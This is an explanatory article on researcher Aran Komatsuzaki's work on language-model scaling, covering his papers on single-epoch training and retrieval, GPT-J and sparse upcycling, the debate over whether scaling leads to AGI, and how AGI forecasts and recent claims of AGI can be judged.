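# Aran Komatsuzaki on scaling and AGI timelines

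## Who Komatsuzaki is and what the scaling debate is about

Aran Komatsuzaki is a machine-learning researcher who has published mainly on language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He co-authored GPT-J, an open language model released in 2021, and shares new AI papers on X, where he had about 180,000 followers in June 2026. Much of his research concerns scaling, which means improving a model by using more parameters, data and computing power. Scaling is also central to the wider debate about whether, and how soon, present methods will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ, so two forecasts of AGI may refer to different things.

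### Career

Komatsuzaki came to the field from mathematics. He earned his doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2023 under Heinrich Matzinger, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project. He had already been writing about language models for four years. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019), a solo paper from the university's School of Mathematics, dealt with how to get more out of a fixed training budget. In another, *Current Limitations of Language Models* (2020), he argued for retrieval, which lets a model look up stored text while it answers rather than rely only on its parameters.

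Komatsuzaki listed both EleutherAI and Georgia Tech as his affiliations on the 2020 paper. According to EleutherAI's website, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the group in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. GPT-3, OpenAI's new model, was the largest neural network yet, with 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI did not release its trained weights. Enthusiasm for scaling was part of EleutherAI's identity. In a first-anniversary post, the group joked about holding out against "scaling-deniers" (EleutherAI, 2021), though that is weak evidence of what any one member thought. In 2021 the group released GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. Komatsuzaki announced it on his blog, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021). His announcement, reposted on cur.at, credits Ben Wang with writing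 the code.

Komatsuzaki then interned at Google Research, which led to the paper *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022). It describes a way to enlarge a trained model that takes relatively little compute. Some of the model's layers are copied into several "experts", and a small added router selects which experts process each token. In the year of his doctorate, he was also last author on *ARB* (Sawada, Paleka and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of hard problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and law. *ARB* reports that GPT-4 and other models of the time scored well below 50% on the more demanding problems.

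Komatsuzaki makes his technical claims in papers but gives his views on AGI in short posts and in an interview on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *EleutherAI's Aran Komatsuzaki on Open-Source Models' Future and Thought Cloning*, which ends with a chapter on the subject.

### Parameters, tokens and scaling laws

A language model contains a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, it reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. One full pass through the training text is an epoch.

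Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. A good approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and working out the adjustments takes about four more operations. A model of 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or just under 17 hours on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The compute is the same whether the 10 billion tokens are all fresh text or 1 billion tokens read over ten epochs. Komatsuzaki's 2019 paper compares how much the model learns in each case.

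Komatsuzaki and colleagues list 0.5 × 10²¹ training operations for BERT-Large, a 345-million-parameter Google model from 2018, 314 × 10²¹ for GPT-3 in 2020, and 2,527 × 10²¹ for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM in 2022. That is a roughly 5,000-fold rise in four years. Solving the formula for the number of training tokens gives about 300 billion for GPT-3.

What did the extra compute buy? Researchers measure a model's error as its loss, the average surprise per token: the less probability the model gave to the token that came next, the higher the loss. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the model's size, its data or its compute. The usual shape is a power law. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about machine learning, works through one in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), using the curve that OpenAI had fitted for GPT-3:

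loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations the 10¹⁵-operations-a-second machine above performs in a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more compute would give a loss of about 1.24.

Because the exponent is small, following the trend can be very expensive even if it is very dependable. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by only about 10%, and at that rate halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute.

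### Three claims that people run together

"Scaling works" can mean any of these:

- A model's error falls predictably as its scale grows.
- Useful abilities follow as the error falls.
- Scale alone will lead to AGI, and soon.

The claim about error has the best support. GPT-3's error matched the prediction from curves fitted to much smaller models. EleutherAI saw something similar with a later model, GPT-NeoX-20B, whose loss kept falling as training continued to 400 billion tokens.

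Benchmark scores for GPT-NeoX-20B also rose over the same run, which is looser evidence for the claim about abilities. Loss is an average over all text, and most text is easy to predict. Branwen compares a model that picks "he" or "she" at random with one that always gets the pronoun right. Any reader would notice the difference, but it changes the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is the surprise in one fair coin toss). A large gain in ability can therefore come with a tiny fall in loss, and the loss curve can't be used to predict which ability will improve. GPT-3 turned out to pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, that this would happen at that size. He writes "I don't know" about what the next large drop in loss would bring.

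GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, not half as Branwen calculates. He compares a loss of about 3.3 for GPT-2 with 1.73 for GPT-3, but the 3.3 is in bits, while OpenAI's curve uses natural logarithms. In the same unit, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3. If anything, this helps his case, since the same jump in ability came with a smaller improvement in loss.

Concluding from this that AGI will arrive soon requires several more premises. Scaling has to produce every ability AGI needs. There has to be enough text, or some substitute for it, and someone has to pay for the scaling. The horizontal axis of a scaling curve is compute, not time, so any date also depends on a separate forecast of chips and spending. Someone can accept everything the curves show and still think AGI is decades off or needs a different kind of system.

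The word "alone" is also ambiguous. Since GPT-3, developers have added a training stage in which a model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as coding problems or proofs, and gets a reward when it succeeds. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. The stage uses compute, so in one sense it is more scaling, but it is also a new method. Rapid progress since 2020 therefore supports "scale plus some further ideas" at least as well as scale alone.

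### The case for scaling

The best-known arguments on each side come from people other than Komatsuzaki, and they are not evidence of what he thinks.

Branwen distinguishes two versions of the scaling hypothesis. In the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. In the weak version, which he ascribes to DeepMind in 2020, AGI will also need very large networks, but researchers must first invent the right algorithms, as if rebuilding a brain one module at a time.

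The argument for the strong version starts from what it takes to predict text. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common and how often spaces occur lowers this to about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words lowers it to just under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People doing the same task get close to 0.7. Most of the gap between a decent model and a person comes from rare, hard cases, where the prediction depends on facts such as that ice cream put in a freezer will not melt, or that a character died ten sentences ago. Branwen argues that a model has to work out what is going on to predict these cases well.

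Branwen also suggests why size would help. A network can handle a few sums by memorising the answers, which is simpler than learning to add. Across an internet's worth of text, it would have to memorise an enormous number of answers, so the rule for addition becomes the simpler solution. Small models trained on little data don't get past memorising. Branwen says researchers still dispute the theory, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

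The essay is worth reading for people on both sides of the debate because it lists ways the argument could fail. The hard cases might be so rare that learning them would take more text than exists. The models might be too small by an enormous factor. The architecture might be incapable of abstraction at any size. Or the models might go on learning surface facts indefinitely. Branwen had found the argument unconvincing for these reasons, and had expected further scaling to be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was well past that size and still followed the scaling curve, and he changed his mind.

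That is decent evidence against an early ceiling, but it doesn't show where a later one might be. Branwen also claims less for text prediction itself than the strong hypothesis might suggest. He calls GPT "Not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI. He gives no date for AGI in the essay, and wrote that what the 2020s would bring depended on investment and on how fast compute grew. He asked whether GPT-3 would set off a race towards models 100 times larger, trained on images and video as well as text and combined with planning and trial-and-error learning. A note added in October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes."

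### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in 2025, stated the opposing view on large language models (LLMs) while still at the company: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He objects to what the scaling curves measure, so his claim could be true even if the curves stay on trend.

As Transformer presents the argument, people learn from little experience and by acting. A teenager in Florida needs 50 supervised hours of driving to qualify for a licence, while Waymo's driverless system has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. Waymo's system is not a language model, so the comparison counts against current learning methods in general. Language models are worse off in one respect, because their parameters stay fixed after training and they do not keep learning from what they do.

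LeCun thinks the missing piece is a world model, an internal picture of how things work that lets an agent predict the result of an action before taking it. His proposed design, JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary rather than every word or pixel, so it can ignore irrelevant detail. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, learned to move unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop the idea.

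Whether a text predictor can form a world model without such a design is partly an empirical question, and the experimental results are mixed. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and its internal activity came to represent the board even though it was never shown the board or the rules. Other researchers trained models on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York until the directions were nearly flawless, but found that the city map implicit in those models was full of nonsensical routes and impossible physics. So good prediction doesn't always produce a sound world model, which is close to the worry on Branwen's own list that models never get past the surface. He and LeCun seem to disagree mainly about whether a feasible amount of data is enough to force a model to learn the deeper solution.

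Ilya Sutskever's position is easy to mistake for LeCun's, but it is different. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and in 2012 helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition network that first made the power of scale obvious to many researchers. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now that the computers are so big, he says, "it's back to the age of research again". This is a judgement about where the next large gains will come from, and it doesn't imply that scaling failed or that larger models will stop improving. Someone could agree with him and still expect AGI soon, as long as they also expected the ideas to come quickly.

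Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a position between the camps. He has said existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, and he sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

The alternatives also have a scaling problem. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds world models, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. To improve as much as GPT-3 did over GPT-2, they will need far more data, ideally first-person video of people doing ordinary chores, which is much harder to collect than text. Some start-ups now pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

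## What his papers and GPT-J show about his view of scaling

Komatsuzaki's technical work is mostly about getting a better model out of a fixed amount of compute. He assumes that larger models trained on more text do better, and looks for ways to reduce the compute they need.

### Fresh text instead of repeated text

In 2019, developers often trained a language model on the same text dozens of times. Komatsuzaki listed 40 epochs for BERT and 70 to 120 for OpenAI's Sparse Transformer. In *One Epoch Is All You Need*, he argued that this was wasteful for web text, because collecting more cost much less than training. Replacing every repeat with new text would take no extra compute.

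He gave two reasons to expect a better model. Ten passes over a dataset offer a tenth of the variety of one pass over ten times as much text. Repetition also leads to overfitting, in which the model memorises the sentences it keeps seeing and lowers its loss on those but not on anything else. Developers usually counter this with regularisation, which makes memorising harder. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of the network at each step. A model that never sees a sentence twice gains nothing by memorising it, so Komatsuzaki thought regularisation would only slow the model down.

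His recipe has three steps:

1. Collect enough text that the model never reads the same passage twice.
2. Remove all regularisation.
3. Hold compute fixed and trade model size against training length until there are about 5 tokens per parameter.

He tested it on a single GPU with sentences from news articles. In the main comparison, he trained one 45-million-parameter model on 45 million tokens ten times over and another on 450 million tokens once, each for 65,000 steps. The single-pass model matched the other's best loss after 20,000 steps, a speed-up of 3.3 times. He repeated the comparison with a smaller and a larger model, then switched both to 45 million parameters to see how much resizing would add to the speed-up.

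| Original model | Speed-up over 5 epochs | Speed-up over 10 epochs | Further speed-up from resizing | Combined (10 epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 million parameters | 1.5× | 1.9× | 2.7× | 5.1× |
| 45 million parameters | 1.8× | 3.3× | none | 3.3× |
| 128 million parameters | 2.6× | 3.3× | 1.3× | 4.3× |

The advantage of fresh text over repeated text grew with the number of repetitions and was smallest for the smallest model. Dropout slowed single-pass training, as Komatsuzaki expected. He found that the loss followed a power law over a long stretch of training, with an exponent of about −0.067, so ten times as many steps would cut the loss by about 14%.

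BERT and GPT-2 had trained for far more than ten epochs, and at over 100 tokens per parameter, so Komatsuzaki thought his recipe might cut the cost of training such models "maybe even by the factor of 10". In the paper, he also called it "very likely" that the results would hold for larger models. Both statements were extrapolations, since his largest model had 128 million parameters, and he asked others to check them at scale.

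### How many tokens per parameter?

Komatsuzaki got the figure of 5 from single-pass runs of the same three model sizes. He plotted loss against compute and noted where each size did best. The ranges overlapped between 1.8 and 11.5 tokens per parameter, and he took roughly the geometric mean. The estimate is rough, and his tokens were whole words, whereas most later models use somewhat smaller units.

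In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind studied the same trade-off with over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

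Komatsuzaki's rule also keeps the ratio of data to model size fixed, so the two grow together, and he pointed out that compute then rises with the square of the training length. Between his paper and the later result, OpenAI researchers recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter. Komatsuzaki was therefore closer to the later result than the builders of the largest models were, although he had assumed rather than shown that the ratio stayed constant at larger sizes.

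His ratio of tokens to parameters was about four times too low. With 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, his rule gives a model of 1.4 billion parameters trained on 7 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives 0.7 billion parameters and 14 billion tokens. However, according to a loss formula that other researchers later fitted to some of the DeepMind results, a model built to his ratio would need only about 18% more compute to reach the same loss as one built to the best ratio.

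### One billion tokens ten times, or ten billion once

Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens ten times takes the same 6 × 10¹⁹ operations as training it on 10 billion tokens once. This setup is about 22 times larger than Komatsuzaki's main experiment, in which the model also had as many parameters as the repeated dataset had tokens. His single-pass model matched the repeated-data model after 31% of the training. At the same rate, ten passes over 1 billion tokens would train the model about as well as one pass over 3.1 billion fresh tokens.

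Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted a formula for this to runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters:

effective tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a fitted constant, about 15.4. Nine repeats of 1 billion tokens give 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−9/15.4)), or about 7.8 billion effective tokens.

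That is only half of their formula, so it looks much more favorable to repetition than Komatsuzaki's result. The other half discounts parameters in the same way when there is too little unique text to make use of them. They estimate that 1 billion unique tokens suit a model of only about 51 million parameters. With both discounts, the ten-pass model has the same predicted loss as one that reads about 3.8 billion fresh tokens once, which is fairly close to Komatsuzaki's figure.

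The nearest direct measurement comes from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, who trained models of several sizes on exactly 1 billion unique tokens. A second pass was worth 93% to 101% as much as fresh text. For their 1-billion-parameter model, the repeated tokens in a four-pass run were worth 59% as much on average. Across another set of runs, the average fell to half at about this many epochs:

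2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

With 10 tokens per parameter, that is about 4.7 epochs. With the dataset fixed at one billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. A 1-billion-parameter model would therefore probably start getting worse well before its tenth epoch.

Komatsuzaki was right that fresh text beats ten passes at equal compute, and by a wide margin. The title overstates the case, though, because a few repeats do very little harm. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model on 44 billion tokens for four epochs, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. They also cite his paper as an example of single-epoch training, which had become usual for large language models by then, but the citation doesn't show that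 his paper caused the change.

### When fresh text runs short

The argument depends on there being more text to collect. In an appendix, Komatsuzaki considered what to do if text ran short, and suggested starting without dropout and increasing it with each pass over the data. He didn't test this because he thought a shortage of data would be "very rare" in this kind of training.

It has since become its own research topic. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) assume that compute is growing faster than the supply of good text. They added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. They then used each of three formulas to choose a model for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and trained those models. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

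| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Here, using the extra compute to train a larger model with fewer passes over the text worked best. The 2.2-billion-parameter model processed less than one token per parameter, counting repeats, so neither 5 nor 20 tokens per parameter is a good guide when the amount of text is fixed. The result also contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues' advice to put more of the compute into extra epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a choice in the earlier analysis.

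Regularisation matters again in this setting. Weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training, cut the overfitting penalty by about 70% when Lovelace and colleagues set it to ten times the standard strength. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that smaller batches probably help in a similar way, because the noise they add to each update makes overfitting harder. Komatsuzaki recommended dropping regularisation only for single-pass training, so these results don't contradict him. But his advice looks too broad even for single-pass training, because he had tested dropout, and Hoffmann and colleagues got a lower loss in less than one epoch by switching to AdamW, an optimiser that differs from Adam mainly in how it applies weight decay.

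*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how far a small dataset can go when compute is unlimited. It combines repeated passes, strong regularisation, larger models and ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. The baseline would need 5.17 times as much data to match the projected limit of this combination at 200 million tokens. Komatsuzaki had asked how to save compute when text was plentiful. Researchers now often need to use extra compute to make up for limited text, which reverses much of his advice.

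One of his side arguments has held up better. BERT learns by filling in masked words, and it had seemed to learn more from each sentence than models that predict text from left to right. Komatsuzaki suggested that this was partly because the masks changed on each pass through the data, so BERT's advantage would shrink with only one pass. He expected the more flexible GPT-2 design to replace it, and for general-purpose text generation it did. By the same argument, masking should help when data has to be repeated. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports this benefit for diffusion language models, which learn by restoring text with varying amounts masked out.

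### What he thought larger models would still lack

Komatsuzaki (2020) wrote *Current Limitations of Language Models* a few months after GPT-3 came out. He compared five ways to get more performance from a given amount of compute: models such as BERT that fill in missing words, attention that uses less compute to allow longer inputs, recurrence (carrying memory forward from one stretch of text to the next), using only part of the network for each token, and retrieval. He thought the first four would leave important gaps.

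BERT-style models struggled with open-ended writing and needed a special dataset for each task. Longer inputs and recurrence help a model predict the ten-thousandth token of a document, but they don't help with roughly the first thousand, because there is little earlier text to draw on. Using only part of the network for each token makes it possible to enlarge a model with little extra computation, but on some tasks performance improved only slowly with size. He also warned that a model trained to imitate human text might not become better than humans.

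Retrieval avoids the problem with early tokens because the model can look up related passages before it has read anything else. In effect, its context becomes the whole training set plus the earlier part of the current document. Komatsuzaki's evidence included question-answering results in which small models with retrieval beat GPT-3. He sketched a way to build retrieval into pretraining by adapting MARGE, a Facebook model that learned to reconstruct a document from related documents. The component that finds the passages would learn together with the language model. This part of the paper was speculative, and he did not build the system.

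The evidence on factual questions soon supported him. Using only its parameters, Chinchilla correctly answered at most 35.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Hoffmann and colleagues list 54.4% for the best system that could look things up. The gap was smaller on one version of TriviaQA, with 64.6% for Chinchilla against 72.5%. In spring 2026, a University of Washington course still taught that small models with retrieval can beat much larger ones, and that retrieval reduces invented facts and lets readers trace an answer to its source.

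Retrieval has done much less for reasoning. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) describes the gains there as marginal and suggests this is because retrievers look for passages that resemble the question. That works well for dates and names, but the passage that would help with a proof may look nothing like the problem. Much of the later progress in reasoning came from training on tasks with checkable answers, which fits his warning about imitation better than it fits his proposed remedy.

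Today's chatbots also look things up differently from the system he sketched. A model typically writes a search query, and a separate search engine returns pages whose text goes into the model's input. Long inputs have made this easier. Komatsuzaki put the practical limit at about a million tokens, and Google's Gemini 1.5 reached that length in 2024. Long-context and tool-using models support his view that models need text from outside their parameters, but most don't use the jointly trained retriever he wanted.

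This paper is hard to reconcile with a belief that scale alone is enough. Just after the most impressive scaling result at the time, he argued that a larger model would still need something else. He was more optimistic in the 2019 paper, where he wrote that continued scaling could probably close the gap between generative models and humans if combined with architectures that stay coherent over longer stretches. This suggests that he expected a great deal from scale plus better designs. Neither paper gives a date for AGI, and a view about language models in 2020 is weak evidence of what he thinks now.

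### GPT-J

GPT-J put some of these ideas into practice, though not the tokens-per-parameter rule. In the release post, Komatsuzaki wrote that he had proposed the project, designed the overall plan and the model's configuration, and advised Ben Wang, who ran the experiments. The model card, Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B*, describes a smaller role for him, advising on experiment design and writing the blog posts. The card lists 6.05 billion parameters and 402 billion training tokens from the Pile, EleutherAI's collection of English text. Training took about five weeks on Google hardware.

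The card compares GPT-J's benchmark results with those OpenAI published for two sizes of GPT-3. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, Winogrande whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to, HellaSwag whether it can pick a sensible continuation, and PIQA whether it has everyday physical knowledge.

| | GPT-J | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
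| Training operations | 1.5 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| LAMBADA | 69.7% | 70.3% | 76.2% |
| Winogrande | 65.3% | 64.5% | 70.2% |
| HellaSwag | 66.1% | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| PIQA | 76.5% | 78.0% | 81.0% |

Komatsuzaki's claim that GPT-J performed "nearly on par" with the GPT-3 model of similar size is fair. GPT-J was slightly behind on three of the four tests and used 25% more training compute. The comparison is approximate because the two teams ran the tests differently and both models may have seen some test questions in training. The full-size GPT-3 was clearly better than both.

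He also called GPT-J the best-performing publicly available model of its type. The card lists one larger public model, Megatron-11B, but gives no scores for it because people who ran the released weights could not reproduce its reported quality. He claimed that GPT-J trained at 151,000 tokens per second, slightly faster than EleutherAI's earlier GPT-Neo on the same hardware, despite having more than twice as many parameters.

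When asked to prove that every cyclic group is abelian, a standard first exercise in group theory, GPT-J produced something that looked like a proof but made no sense. Komatsuzaki wrote in the post that there was "still a huge gap with human-level accuracy". He made no prediction about when that gap would close.

GPT-J was trained on about 66 tokens per parameter, far more than the 5 he had recommended two years earlier. His old rule would have spent the same compute on a model of about 22 billion parameters and 110 billion tokens. The post says only that the design closely followed the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. Whether or not he had this in mind, the smaller model was more practical to run. GPT-J needed just over 12 GB of memory, as he told a user on Twitter, while a 22-billion-parameter model would have needed around 45 GB. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Chinchilla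 ratio is optimal only for the training budget, and that developers now deliberately train small models on far more tokens than it recommends because they are cheap to use.

### Sparse upcycling

*One Epoch Is All You Need* had named mixture-of-experts models as a promising idea that researchers had neglected because such models overfit. In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki and colleagues converted trained models into this kind, usually by turning half of the feedforward layers into sets of 32 experts, and then continued training. After extra training with about half of the original compute, the enlarged models clearly beat the originals on language and image benchmarks. A language model of the same design trained from scratch caught up after about 120% of the original model's compute, so the method suits people with a trained model and a limited budget. *OLMoE* (2024) lists MiniCPM, Qwen2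 and reportedly Mixtral among the models that used it. OLMoE's developers tried upcycling and decided against it, partly because the new model has to keep some of the old one's design choices.

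## What he has said publicly about AGI and sceptics

Komatsuzaki does not say in his papers when he expects AGI. A search of his public remarks found no statement that gives a year or a probability, and no reply to a particular sceptic. He may well have made such a statement, but without it this report can't attribute a timeline to him or judge its accuracy. The closest thing found is a remark that someone else remembers.

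### "Gonna take over everything"

Ethan Caballero, then a master's student at the Montreal AI institute Mila, recalled Komatsuzaki's early view of scaling in a spring 2022 interview, The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*. Caballero had known since 2017 about a Baidu paper which found that deep learning improves predictably with scale, but he had stayed neutral about it. He says Komatsuzaki told him in 2019 that "this is the thing" and that it was "gonna take over everything". Caballero credits their conversations with getting him interested in scaling laws a little before OpenAI's work made them popular in 2020.

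Komatsuzaki probably did say something of the kind. The person reporting it was paraphrasing a three-year-old conversation, after GPT-3 had made the remark look prescient. He was also a keen believer in scaling, known for publicising a sweatshirt about scale being all you need and AGI coming. But he credited someone else with spotting the trend first, and the date fits, because *One Epoch Is All You Need* came out the same year as the conversation.

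What he meant is less clear. "This" seems to refer to the finding that models improve predictably with scale, and "everything" could mean machine-learning research or something much broader. If he meant research on language models, he was both right and early. If he meant that scale alone would produce AGI, the remark would be hard to reconcile with his 2020 paper on the limits of language models. In Caballero's account, Komatsuzaki mentioned neither AGI nor a date.

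### The podcast and the X account

Komatsuzaki talked about AGI in episode 12 of Unsupervised Learning, in a segment that starts 38 minutes in. Episode 23 was released on 14 December 2023, so he probably gave the interview earlier that year, when GPT-4 was new. The episode notes list the segment as "Aran's thoughts on AGI" but don't summarise it, so they aren't evidence of what he expected.

His X account is a poor guide to his opinions because much of it shares other people's work. Someone who shares a paper predicting AGI by 2030 may agree with it, doubt it or just think followers will want to see it. In June 2026 the news aggregator Digg used a machine classifier to sort 180 of his posts by purpose and topic. It labelled 80 posts (44.4%) as informing and 48 (26.7%) as announcing. AGI timelines were not among the seven topics it listed.

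That fits an account mostly about new research, but it doesn't show that he never writes about AGI. If one post in a hundred were about AGI, a random sample of 180 would contain about two such posts on average, and none at all about 16% of the time. Two posts would be unlikely to get their own topic, and a classifier could easily put them under another one. The sample is also recent, so it doesn't cover what he wrote when GPT-3 or GPT-4 came out.

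### What it takes to score an AGI forecast

To score a forecast of AGI, we need a date, a definition and a test everyone can use to check whether the definition has been met. Most public remarks about AGI lack at least one of these. Alex Irpan (2024), an AI researcher, gave a date and a definition in a blog post revisiting his August 2020 forecast. Both times he defined AGI as AI that "matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95%+) economically valuable work".

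| Probability that AGI has arrived | Forecast of August 2020 | Forecast of January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2035 | by 2028 |
| 25% | not given | by 2035 |
| 50% | by 2045 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 |

Irpan became more open to AGI arriving soon but did not change his 50% date. Someone who heard only that he had "shortened his timelines" might have guessed that his whole forecast had moved.

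The Brier score is a common way to score such numbers. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Irpan's 10% for 2028 will score 0.81 if AGI has arrived by then and 0.01 if it hasn't. A single result like that is weak evidence of his judgement, since events with a 10% chance do happen and it takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck.

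In the same interview as his story about Komatsuzaki, Caballero gave his own AGI forecast, which could easily be mistaken for Komatsuzaki's. Caballero's median date was 2040, and he put the chance of AGI by about 2035 at 10%. Irpan's later forecast put it at 25%. If AGI arrives by 2035, Caballero's Brier score for that date will be 0.81 and Irpan's 0.56, where lower is better. If it doesn't, Caballero will score 0.01 and Irpan 0.06.

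Even that comparison is a bit unfair, because Caballero's definition is less demanding. He wanted autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable tasks", and "most" could be reached well before 95%. He also agreed that a system that could talk like a person but couldn't do robotics would not be AGI. The robotics requirement was a large part of why he ruled out AGI in the next five years, because he thought learning from video scaled much worse than learning from text and the hardware wouldn't be fast enough in time.

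His interviewer objected that very good coding models would speed up engineers, and therefore everything else. Caballero acknowledged this and conceded that AGI might take ten years, but not five. The five years end in spring 2027. If AI overtakes people at nearly all desk work before then but robots lag behind, his prediction will be right under his own definition of AGI but wrong under one that covers only intellectual work.

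Sceptics' claims can be just as hard to score. LeCun's statement that scaling LLMs won't be enough to reach human-level AI has no date. If AGI does arrive, people will still have to agree on whether the system was just a scaled-up LLM, which is already subjective because of the training methods added since GPT-3.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the release as the beginning of "the AGI era". Brockman thought people might look back on this as the period when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold for AGI. Both companies also have an obvious commercial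 interest in whether AGI is thought to have arrived.

An earlier claim of this kind did include criteria. *AGI is Here*, a forum post from February 2026, responded to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, which had come out on the same day that month. The writer tried to reconstruct what they would have expected of AGI in 2018, before GPT-2, and began with the abilities to think, plan and achieve goals. Readers can argue with these criteria, but "able to plan" has no threshold, and a standard recalled in 2026, with the new models already in use, is weaker than one written in 2018.

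The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed. There are many, and none is generally accepted. In Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. For both, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Other proposals include Nils Nilsson's employment test, based on the jobs people do, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which a written exam can't settle because a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

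ARC-AGI-3 comes closest of the newer benchmarks to measuring how well a system copes with something new. It places an agent in an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions, so the agent has to work out the goal and the rules before it can plan. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the benchmark, and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

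A 2025 forecast that a model would reach 90% on this benchmark by the end of 2026 would be right with one setup and wrong with the other, so a good test has to specify the setup as well as the pass mark. The higher score seems the fairer measure of what Astra can do, since people can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

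Astra's other results are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that very few people could attempt. It also reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Benchmark designers choose tasks that current models often fail, and a person wouldn't get full marks either, so these percentages don't measure the share of human work Astra can do. Still, a system that matched people at 95% of economically valuable work would probably do better than this on routine computer tasks.

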